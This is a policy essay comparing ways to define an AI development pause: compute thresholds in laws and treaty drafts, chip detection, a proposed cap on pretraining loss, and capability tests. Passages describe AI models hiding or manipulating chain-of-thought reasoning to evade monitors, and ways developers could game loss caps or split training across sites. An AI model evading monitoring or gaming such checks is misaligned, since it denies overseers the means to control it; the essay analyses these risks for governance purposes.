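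Training at GPT-4's scale has also become routine. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 such runs a month, or one every 31 hours, compared with 90 to 100 days for GPT-4's original run.

### Thresholds in current law

Legislators already use training compute to decide who has to test and report, but not to ban anything. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all contain a compute threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also contained one, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

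| Rule | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk"; the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | The developer must publish information about the model and report serious incidents; those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
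| New York, RAISE Act (in effect from January 2027) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Duties close to California's |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to report the training and its safety tests to the federal government |

The EU threshold is about half of GPT-4's estimated compute. Models above it are presumed to pose systemic risk, but a developer can argue that its model does not, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably exceeded it.

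The American threshold is ten times higher and initially covered no companies. In Epoch AI's data, the first model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. So a fixed threshold can go from covering no companies to covering most of the leading ones in two years.

The order's much lower figure for biology is the only one in the table that depends on what a model is for. It reflects a reading of "more powerful" as "more dangerous". The order also required companies to report computing clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second, if fast networks connected the machines. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the American law firm Fenwick, warns that developers might avoid such rules by training across several smaller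 sites.

### Limits in proposed treaties

Treaty proposals go further and ban training above a certain size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight of them and found that four specify a limit. Two of the four are *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which mentions 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling. The table adds a comparison with GPT-4.

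| Proposal | Ban on training above | Compared with GPT-4 | Licence or monitoring above | Cap on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | About 1/21 | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | None; monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | About half | Not specified | Not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | About 48 times | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second |
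| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | About 48 times | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second |

The strictest limit, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, is a thousand times lower than the loosest, 10<sup>27</sup>. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the loosest limit would have allowed every model with a public estimate. The strictest would have prohibited training GPT-4 in 2022.

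The gap partly reflects different aims. Aguirre's cap is meant only to prevent runaway superintelligence, while Scher and colleagues want new models to stay below the current frontier as a precaution. They wrote their draft to carry out the 2025 Statement, yet their limit is stricter than the one in the 2023 letter. If nobody knows where superintelligence begins, a ban on it can stop more training than a ban on anything beyond GPT-4, even though the superintelligence ban sounds narrower.

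### The MIRI limits in detail

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, an amount of compute that would have cost about a million dollars in 2025. Before a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the developer would have to show its training code, data and compute estimate to an international technical body. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and halt the training if it saw worrying abilities. Anyone could train a model below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without permission.

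A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments could not realistically stop people from running those models, but they might prevent large modifications.

The draft would also require owners of any connected group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s to place it in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. In a week, an unmonitored group of that size could complete the training that needs no permission, but it would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Declared facilities could continue to run existing models. If inspectors could not establish what the chips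 were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

The technical body could approve training runs above the limit for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China vetoed them.

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", but inspectors would not have to apply that definition, because the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This largely avoids the problem of fair notice, since an engineer can calculate FLOP in advance. Numerical limits also leave less room for argument than descriptions do. One precedent they cite is the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

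Scher and colleagues "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system", but they settle for compute because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training is done.

### Finding the chips

A low limit is harder to enforce because a violator needs fewer chips. The table uses the same assumptions as MIRI's calculation for 16 H100s, and the descriptions of larger sites come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

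| H100 chips | What an observer could see | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Nothing unusual | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hotel's or hospital's | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | A large cooling plant, unusual for the building's size | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
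| 100,000 | A very large site that is difficult to hide | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if the owner isn't trying to hide them. Below that size, detection gets much worse. The evidence is thin, since it comes mainly from one program that searched satellite images. The program found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power of 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. A government that disguised its site might be able to hide 10,000 chips or more.

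A ban on training above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP is therefore reasonably easy to check, because a hidden site would have to be huge or run for years. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> is harder to check, because someone could exceed it in four months with the hardware in one container. MIRI accepts that a higher limit would be easier to monitor but gives this little weight, and it concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find every group of 16 chips.

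New chips are easier to control than existing ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced printing machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory. But Epoch AI could identify the owners of only 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace most of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for.

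Al Ramiah and colleagues propose the Compute Pause Button, a system that would build much of the enforcement into the hardware. With offline licensing, a chip would work only while it held a valid licence, so a regulator could stop training by refusing to renew licences. Another mechanism would let a chip exchange data only with a fixed group of other chips, which would cap the size of a cluster. Governments would add a global chip registry, identity checks on buyers, export controls and production quotas.

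Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware features are not ready, so a regulator may not yet be able to stop training at once, despite what the name suggests. Scher and colleagues expect that versions secure enough to resist a determined government would take two to five years to develop, and would rely at first on inspectors at each site. Existing chips would also need new security features, which they hope engineers could add within one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

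### Why superintelligence has no FLOP figure

GPT-4 has a true training total, even if OpenAI has not published it. Superintelligence has no such figure, because no one has built it.

MIRI explains why extrapolation does not solve the problem. Scaling laws predict only loss, which nobody can reliably translate into a level of ability. They also assume that training methods and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly. Tests cannot fully establish what today's models can do, so the starting point is also uncertain.

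Biology doesn't narrow the range much. By one common but very uncertain estimate, the human brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that rate, a person reaches about 10<sup>24</sup> operations by age 30, which happens to be MIRI's limit. In a 2020 forecast for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated that evolution used about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, counting the nervous systems of all the animals that ever lived. The low figure is relevant if developers find a method that learns as efficiently as a person, and the high one if they have to repeat evolution's search. Neither figure shows how much more compute a machine would need to go well beyond humans.

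MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake hard. That is a good reason to set a low limit, but it doesn't favour any particular number. By the same reasoning, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would be safer than 10<sup>24</sup>, and 10<sup>22</sup> safer still. The choice depends on how much useful AI people are willing to give up. MIRI describes its own limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP as a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much compute using the methods available when the agreement begins.

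### How better methods weaken a fixed limit

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. If the requirement falls by a factor of $r$ a year, then after $t$ years an ability that once took $C_0$ takes

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^t}.$$

With $C_0$ = 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4 and $r$ = 3, the requirement after three years is 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> / 27, or about 7.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which is below MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. The result depends heavily on $r$.

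| Yearly reduction | Compute for GPT-4's ability after 3 years | Time until it is below 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time until it is below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 4.4 years | 11 years |
| 3 times | 7.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 2.8 years | 7 years |
| 10 times | 2.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 1.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 60 times | 9.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | 9 months | 1.9 years |

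The threefold estimate, the best known, comes from a 2024 study of pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a similar rate from the falling price of running models, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. But the 2024 figure leaves out post-training, which has become much more important since. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training adds another factor of three a year, for a total of about ninefold a year.

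More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found rates of 16 to 60 times a year for models released between 2023 and 2025, and forecast about 20 for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200. Ho and colleagues got a median of about 10 from their capability index, but individual results ran from 2 to 400 and they consider the method unreliable. Tenfold a year is a sensible working figure, but it is too uncertain for a treaty to depend on.

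Microsoft trained Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, on about 9.8 trillion tokens, which took roughly 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. On Epoch AI's index, it scores about as well as GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier and used some 25 times as much compute. The compute needed to reach that score therefore fell by a factor of about six per year. GPT-4's level of ability was already achievable within the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit almost a year before Scher and colleagues proposed that limit.

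The term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading because it also covers improvements in training data. Microsoft trained Phi-4, for example, largely on synthetic text, much of it generated by stronger models. Ho thinks better data may account for most of the recent gains.

The gains may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer's advantage over an older design grew with compute, from about 6 times at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If most advances work like this, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, because developers could not reach the scale at which new methods help most. That would be an argument for compute limits. But the experiments used at most 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and the conclusions about modern models depend on extrapolating the results to a hundred thousand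 times more compute.

The same arithmetic applies to superintelligence, except that $C_0$ is unknown. If building it would take 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP with today's methods, and the requirement fell tenfold a year, a developer could build it within Aguirre's limit after one year and within MIRI's after four.

Regulators could respond by lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever a model reaches a given score on broad tests of ability with less compute than any earlier model. But each reduction makes violations harder to find. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart calculate that at threefold progress per year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Satellites can detect a site with 10,000 H100s but probably not one with 1,000. This is why Scher and colleagues would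 also restrict research.

### Loopholes and proposed answers

A rule that counts only pretraining would miss much of what makes recent models capable. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. California adds all later training to the total. Scher and colleagues also count reinforcement learning as training, and their limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on further training of older models seems low enough to restrict it. They put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the model it was built on at 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Those figures are rounded, but the additional training probably exceeded 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

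Leaving out experiments is a bigger gap. Epoch's comparison covers only the final training runs, and Epoch considers OpenAI's total for GPT-5 likely to be higher once experiments are included. Aguirre explicitly excludes discarded trial models. A company could therefore use most of its compute to search for a better method, then apply that method in a final run just below the limit.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer reuse training that somebody else has done. Epoch AI's newsletter cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance for about 3% of the teacher's compute. Aguirre would add the teacher's training compute to the student's. Under that rule, Phi-4's total would rise above 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, because it would include the compute used to train the far larger models that generated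 its training text. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took a simpler approach and covered any model distilled from a covered one, if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

Aguirre's rule is the more thorough of the two, but it is hard to apply. Much of the text on the internet now comes from chatbots, so almost any new language model learns a little from GPT-4 or its successors. Aguirre would exclude text that a person has significantly changed, but no one can check that for trillions of tokens. A workable rule would probably have to apply only when a developer deliberately collects a stronger model's outputs.

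Limits on training don't restrict inference compute, so a company could stop training and still get better results by running more copies of an existing model for longer. Aguirre's cap of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second is meant to prevent the most extreme cases, but it is very high. A group of 10,000 agents, each producing 50 tokens a second with a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, would need about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second, assuming two operations per token for each parameter in use. The cap would allow more than 2,000 such groups to work together. Even with a model 100 times larger, one group would stay well below the cap.

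In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer through use alone. That judgement looks much less secure now that OpenAI's agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If it no longer holds, inspectors would have to check what each model was being used for, which is harder than stopping new training. They could stop new training by limiting the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than inference does.

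A developer might also split a large run into smaller ones. Ten rounds of 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP on the same older model would each be within MIRI's limit for post-training but would add up to nine times that limit. Inspectors would see the pattern, because any run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP needs their approval. A hundred rounds of 9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP would need no approval, but on 16 H100s they would take nearly two years. California's cumulative count would work better here, and a treaty could easily adopt it.

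The last loophole is to spread one run over many sites. Training used to need fast connections between all the chips, which kept them in one building, but newer methods exchange data much less often. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that this increases the risk of "compute structuring", in which developers arrange their hardware to stay below regulatory thresholds. Sixteen H100s can do about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a year. If slow connections did not reduce efficiency, 42 such groups could match GPT-4's training compute in that time, using chips worth about $21 million.

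MIRI's draft treats chips that work together on one task as a single cluster wherever they are, so those 42 groups would be illegal. It also limits each unmonitored group to 1,280 gigabytes of memory. In many of the newer methods, each site holds a full copy of the model. Standard training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so the memory limit would restrict such a model to roughly 80 billion parameters. That is enough for a model like Phi-4. Developers could divide a larger model between sites, but training would be slower.

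Inspectors would still have to find the 42 sites, none of which would look unusual from outside. For this reason, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing. Buying 672 H100s leaves sales records, and running the chips requires staff, even if they are in 42 different towns.

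## Pretraining loss as the criterion

A fixed limit on compute gets looser every year as developers learn to train more capable models with the same amount of compute. A limit on pretraining loss would not loosen in this way, because it applies to how well the pretrained model predicts text, regardless of how much compute the training took. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits of this kind in November 2026, and within two weeks Anthropic published its objections and its own data.

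### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki wants laboratories to publish their pretraining losses and base shared safety standards on them. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, by Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, quotes the central idea that developers would adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

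Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first limit were a loss of 0.75, and the milestone were a monitoring system that caught 99 out of 100 planted attempts at sabotage. A developer could train models down to 0.75 but no further until its monitoring system reached that milestone. Then a new limit, say 0.70, would apply. Larsen and colleagues note that the proposal does not name anyone to judge such matters.

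Pachocki chose loss because he thinks pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence, which later methods mostly harness. He also points out that predicting text and compressing it are equivalent. An ideal compression program uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token to which the model gave probability $p$, so the average number of bits per token is the loss divided by $\ln 2$. On OpenAI's test code, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which works out at 1.31 bits per token. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 would need 1.10 bits, so its compressed files would be 16% smaller. OpenAI says a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, though the gain in compression seems modest.

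OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, close to a perplexity of 2. At the 2026 pace that Cotra and Denain estimated, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with nearly three years at its pace from 2022 to 2025. The recent pace is uncertain, since Techkoll reports that METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

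The proposal links loss to monitoring for a reason Pachocki had given in September in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI checks on its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes while it works on a problem. It tries not to reward or punish the content of that text, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. But OpenAI's tests show that it can rely on this method less and less. One cause is that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. If so, a lower loss makes a model both more capable and harder to monitor.

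### Why loss might work better than compute

Some of the best evidence for preferring loss to compute came from Anthropic. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, revealed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, often far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that these included models that advanced the frontier. Aguirre's proposed limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would have allowed all the models below 10<sup>26</sup>. They would also have fallen below the American reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP if only single training runs counted, though California's law adds later training to the total.

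Under the scaling law $L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$, a better training method lowers $a$ or raises $b$. If a rule sets a minimum loss $L$ instead of a maximum compute $C$, such a method makes the best permitted base model cheaper to train but cannot improve it. This still makes enforcement harder, because more companies can afford to reach the limit, and some may be willing to cross it.

In a comment that Mowshowitz collected, the pseudonymous Tenobrus similarly called loss "directionally much better than just compute", because more efficient use of compute seems to account for much of the recent acceleration in AI research. Tenobrus works at METR but was speaking personally. Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for limits.

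Loss also remains informative for longer than most tests. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Unlike a benchmark score, which stops at 100%, loss can keep improving until it reaches the limit set by the text's unpredictability.

A developer could use loss readings taken during training to stop a run before it crosses a limit. But developers usually end a run by shrinking the adjustments that each batch of text makes to the model, which lowers the loss quickly. A model at 0.77 shortly before that stage might finish at 0.74, so a limit of 0.75 would have to apply to the finished base model, and the developer would need to forecast the final loss during training.

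A loss limit would also cover models that the public never sees. Anthropic's published curve ends with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors, and its capability score is well above that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. A rule that applied only to released models would have covered none of the three.

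Compute is much easier to verify than pretraining loss. Inspectors can count chips and check electricity use from outside, but evidence of a model's loss exists only on the developer's own computers. To verify the loss, inspectors need access to the base model, which is among the most valuable things an AI company owns.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's loss curve going back to Claude 1, and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He agrees with the broader aim because he thinks developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting, but he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

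The first is that loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. Techkoll, citing Kaplan's article, reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capability with almost no change in loss. The table gives oaoage's examples. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds many private benchmarks. They are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public scores.

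| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal to 3.6 and 3.7 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal to 3.5 and 3.7 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal to 3.5 and 3.6 | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, but both o1 and o3 outscore it.

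These examples show loss when it was least useful as a criterion, because they date from 2024 and early 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining was improving slowly and reinforcement learning was new. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning and pretraining might be "hitting a wall". Judging by OpenAI's losses, its pretraining has improved faster in 2026. METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss has also been falling faster this year, though the change is less clear, partly because its loss never went flat. A limit on loss would therefore restrict more of the industry's progress now than it would have in 2024, but it would still miss the gains from reasoning.

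Kaplan's second objection is that developers can game the measure. According to oaoage, they can change the figure by arranging training or formatting the test differently.

The third drawback is that a cap would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica, drawing on the same article, adds that laboratories could spend the capped period looking for better ways to train models.

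Pachocki's September essay supports Kaplan's worry about reinforcement learning. Pachocki warns that a model with generally well-meaning thoughts can learn to bend them to fit its goal if developers train it hard enough on very difficult objectives. The essay also contains the best argument for a cap. People can read a model's reasoning when it gains ability by reasoning at length in writing, but there may be nothing to read when the gain comes from better pretraining. So a cap would hold back the kind of progress that is harder to monitor, while favouring the kind that is more likely to distort a model's goals. No published evidence settles which danger is greater, and the answer could change if models learn to disguise their written reasoning, which Pachocki says they are already getting better at manipulating.

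Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research together. Anthropic intends to share such data with OpenAI and others. Four days earlier, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but had not named a concrete metric, and Kaplan's list partly answers that complaint. The list also puts Anthropic's position closer to OpenAI's than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had asked for limits on perplexity "and other measurements", and according to Larsen and colleagues, he himself listed progress outside pretraining among the proposal's difficulties.

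### How much progress a cap would leave

Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve when their loss stays the same. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov used every reasoning model with a known base model and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the available machine. The study then fitted the equation

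$$\text{ECI} = \alpha + \beta L + \gamma t,$$

where $L$ is the base model's loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and $t$ is the reasoning model's release date. The coefficient $\gamma$ gives the yearly gain for models with equal loss. The equation fits well, with an R² of 0.90, which means that loss and date together account for 90% of the variation in scores.

| Quantity | Estimate | Confidence interval |
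|---|---|---|
| Yearly ECI gain at fixed loss | 6.9 points | 4.8 to 9.0 (95%) |
| Yearly ECI gain of the best open-weight models | 13.3 points | 11.6 to 14.9 (90%) |
| First figure as a share of the second | 52% | 35% to 75% (95%) |

If these results apply to the leading laboratories, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. A gain of 20 points, which takes 1.5 years on the current trend, would take about 2.9 years under a cap. Across the interval for $\gamma$, that time could range from 2.2 to 4.2 years.

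Ivanov doubts that the results transfer reliably to closed models, especially if a cap left post-training and inference compute as the only ways to improve. Companies would then move people and chips from pretraining to those methods, and progress might be faster than 6.9 points a year, so Ivanov describes a halving as the most a cap could achieve. But gains from post-training could also run out sooner if the base models stopped improving. Raschka describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its knowledge and post-training as the stage that lets the model use it. If so, post-training can draw only a limited amount out of a fixed base model. Nobody has tested either possibility, because no laboratory has worked under a cap.

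Open-weight models may also be a misleading sample. Their developers, unlike the leading laboratories, can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, so some of the 6.9 points may come from other companies' pretraining.

Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a cap, at least if a reasonable third party judged compliance, though they prefer other ways of slowing down. They mainly worry that companies would keep finding better pretraining methods without using them. Someone could steal or leak those methods, and a company that broke its promise could catch up very quickly. They would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well as training runs, which brings back the difficulty of regulating ideas.

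### Why laboratories cannot compare their losses

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so their loss values can't be compared directly. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that, according to Kaplan, only the shapes of the curves can be compared. If one company's code is full of repeated boilerplate and another's is dense and unusual, the first will report a lower loss even if the models are equally good.

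Loss per token depends on the tokenizer as well as the text, so testing models on the same text would not be enough. OpenAI, for example, changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose two models both give the word "chocolate" a probability of one quarter. If one treats it as a single token and the other splits it in two, their average losses per token are 1.39 and 0.69, but both have a loss of 0.15 per character. Ivanov's study used a tokenizer-independent loss, so this kind of correction is practical.

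A shared test set would need text that no model had seen in training. Ivanov used only material from after every model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. As new models are trained on more recent text, the testers would have to replace the old passages. The new passages might be easier or harder, so each time the testers would need to run some older models on both sets to make the results comparable.

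The mix of text used to measure loss might matter less than critics feared. Toby Ord objected that OpenAI measures loss on code, while its recent models are trained with more focus on code, which could exaggerate their improvement. Ivanov measured loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the main result hardly changed. Results from individual datasets agreed less closely, so a shared test should combine several.

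The test text would need to be kept secret because a company under a cap wants its loss to look high, and it could use the text to train its model to predict those passages badly. With an ordinary benchmark, the concern is that a company will train on the questions to score higher. An outside body would have to hold the text and run the test on each company's base models. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could create a shared dataset fairly easily. Getting companies to let that party test their unreleased models may be harder.

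### How to game a cap

Ivanov uses the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, as do Larsen and colleagues. If the model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, its loss on the first such token is $-\ln 0$, which is infinite, so its average loss is infinite too. The model could still be extremely capable, but a cap based on pretraining loss would not restrict it.

An auditor would notice an infinite loss, but a company could inflate its loss more discreetly. Suppose one token in 1,000 belongs to a rare category, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of $e^{-50}$. Each one adds 50 to the total, so the average loss rises by 50 / 1,000, or 0.05. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then have a measured loss of 0.75. At OpenAI's pace in 2026, that would hide about four months of progress.

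Auditors could find this trick by looking at the losses on individual tokens, not only the average. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors also read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out any ability the company had hidden. If a little training on ordinary text cut the loss from 0.75 to 0.70, the lower figure should count.

Some cases would be harder because the company might have an honest reason for its choices. Training a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps in the middle of a text, might make it slightly worse at predicting the next token. The company could also adopt an unusual tokenizer or a dataset that raises the loss in a way extra training does not easily undo. A rule would have to specify which kinds of training it covers, which would give developers a reason to invent others.

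### What a loss cap could establish about superintelligence

No level of loss corresponds to superintelligence. Definitions of superintelligence compare machines with people, but next-token prediction is a poor basis for that comparison. In a 2022 experiment, Redwood Research found that people were worse at next-token prediction than even fairly small language models, which were far from superintelligent. A regulator therefore cannot set the limit just short of how well the best humans predict text.

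Extrapolating from past models does not help much either. OpenAI can report that mathematical breakthroughs began at a loss of about 0.76, but it learned this only after training the model. The estimate that transformative abilities will follow at 0.68 to 0.70 is a guess by people who know the data. A system could also be "transformative" and still fall well short of the Statement's definition.

Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki himself lists an "unknown floor" among the difficulties. Loss cannot fall to zero because some of any text is unpredictable, such as the arbitrary name a programmer gives a variable, but nobody knows how low it can go. A model with a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's test still has a lot of room to improve if the floor is 0.50. If the floor is 0.68, the model has almost nothing left to learn from that text, and the last few hundredths of loss might reflect the hardest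 reasoning in it.

A low loss also does not guarantee reliable answers. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, and its first choice is always right. A second model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 nine times out of ten and 0.01 the tenth time. Its loss is lower, at 0.47, but its first choice is wrong in a tenth of cases. O'Shei objects more broadly that a regulator cannot predict from perplexity what an agent will do when someone gives it access to real systems.

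A cap at the lowest loss that any laboratory had reached would be a reference-model threshold, like the one in the 2023 letter. No developer could start from a base model that predicts text better than the ones researchers have already had a chance to study. This would limit one route to superintelligence, and the limit would probably be important given how quickly losses fell in 2026.

A cap on pretraining loss would leave open another route, through post-training. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build even smarter ones despite the cap, for instance by finding a kind of training that next-token loss does not measure. In the September essay, Pachocki also writes that AI can become very dangerous without exceeding every human ability, as long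 as it surpasses "enough of them". A laboratory could therefore stay within the cap and still build the system that the Statement is meant to prevent.

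## Capability tests as the criterion

A pause can be defined by what systems can do, however developers build them. The test could be a score for general ability, the length of task a system can complete, or a particular dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A laboratory that obeyed a loss cap but still reached superintelligence through post-training would break such a rule.

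### General ability scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. It ranks models against each other but doesn't show where people would fall. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that compares AI with people. It defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of "a well-educated adult". Tegmark and Bengio are among the co-authors.

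The score is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results. It divides thinking into ten domains, each worth 10%. Testers give the system tasks adapted from human intelligence tests and add up the results. A total of 100% means AGI.

| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
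| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
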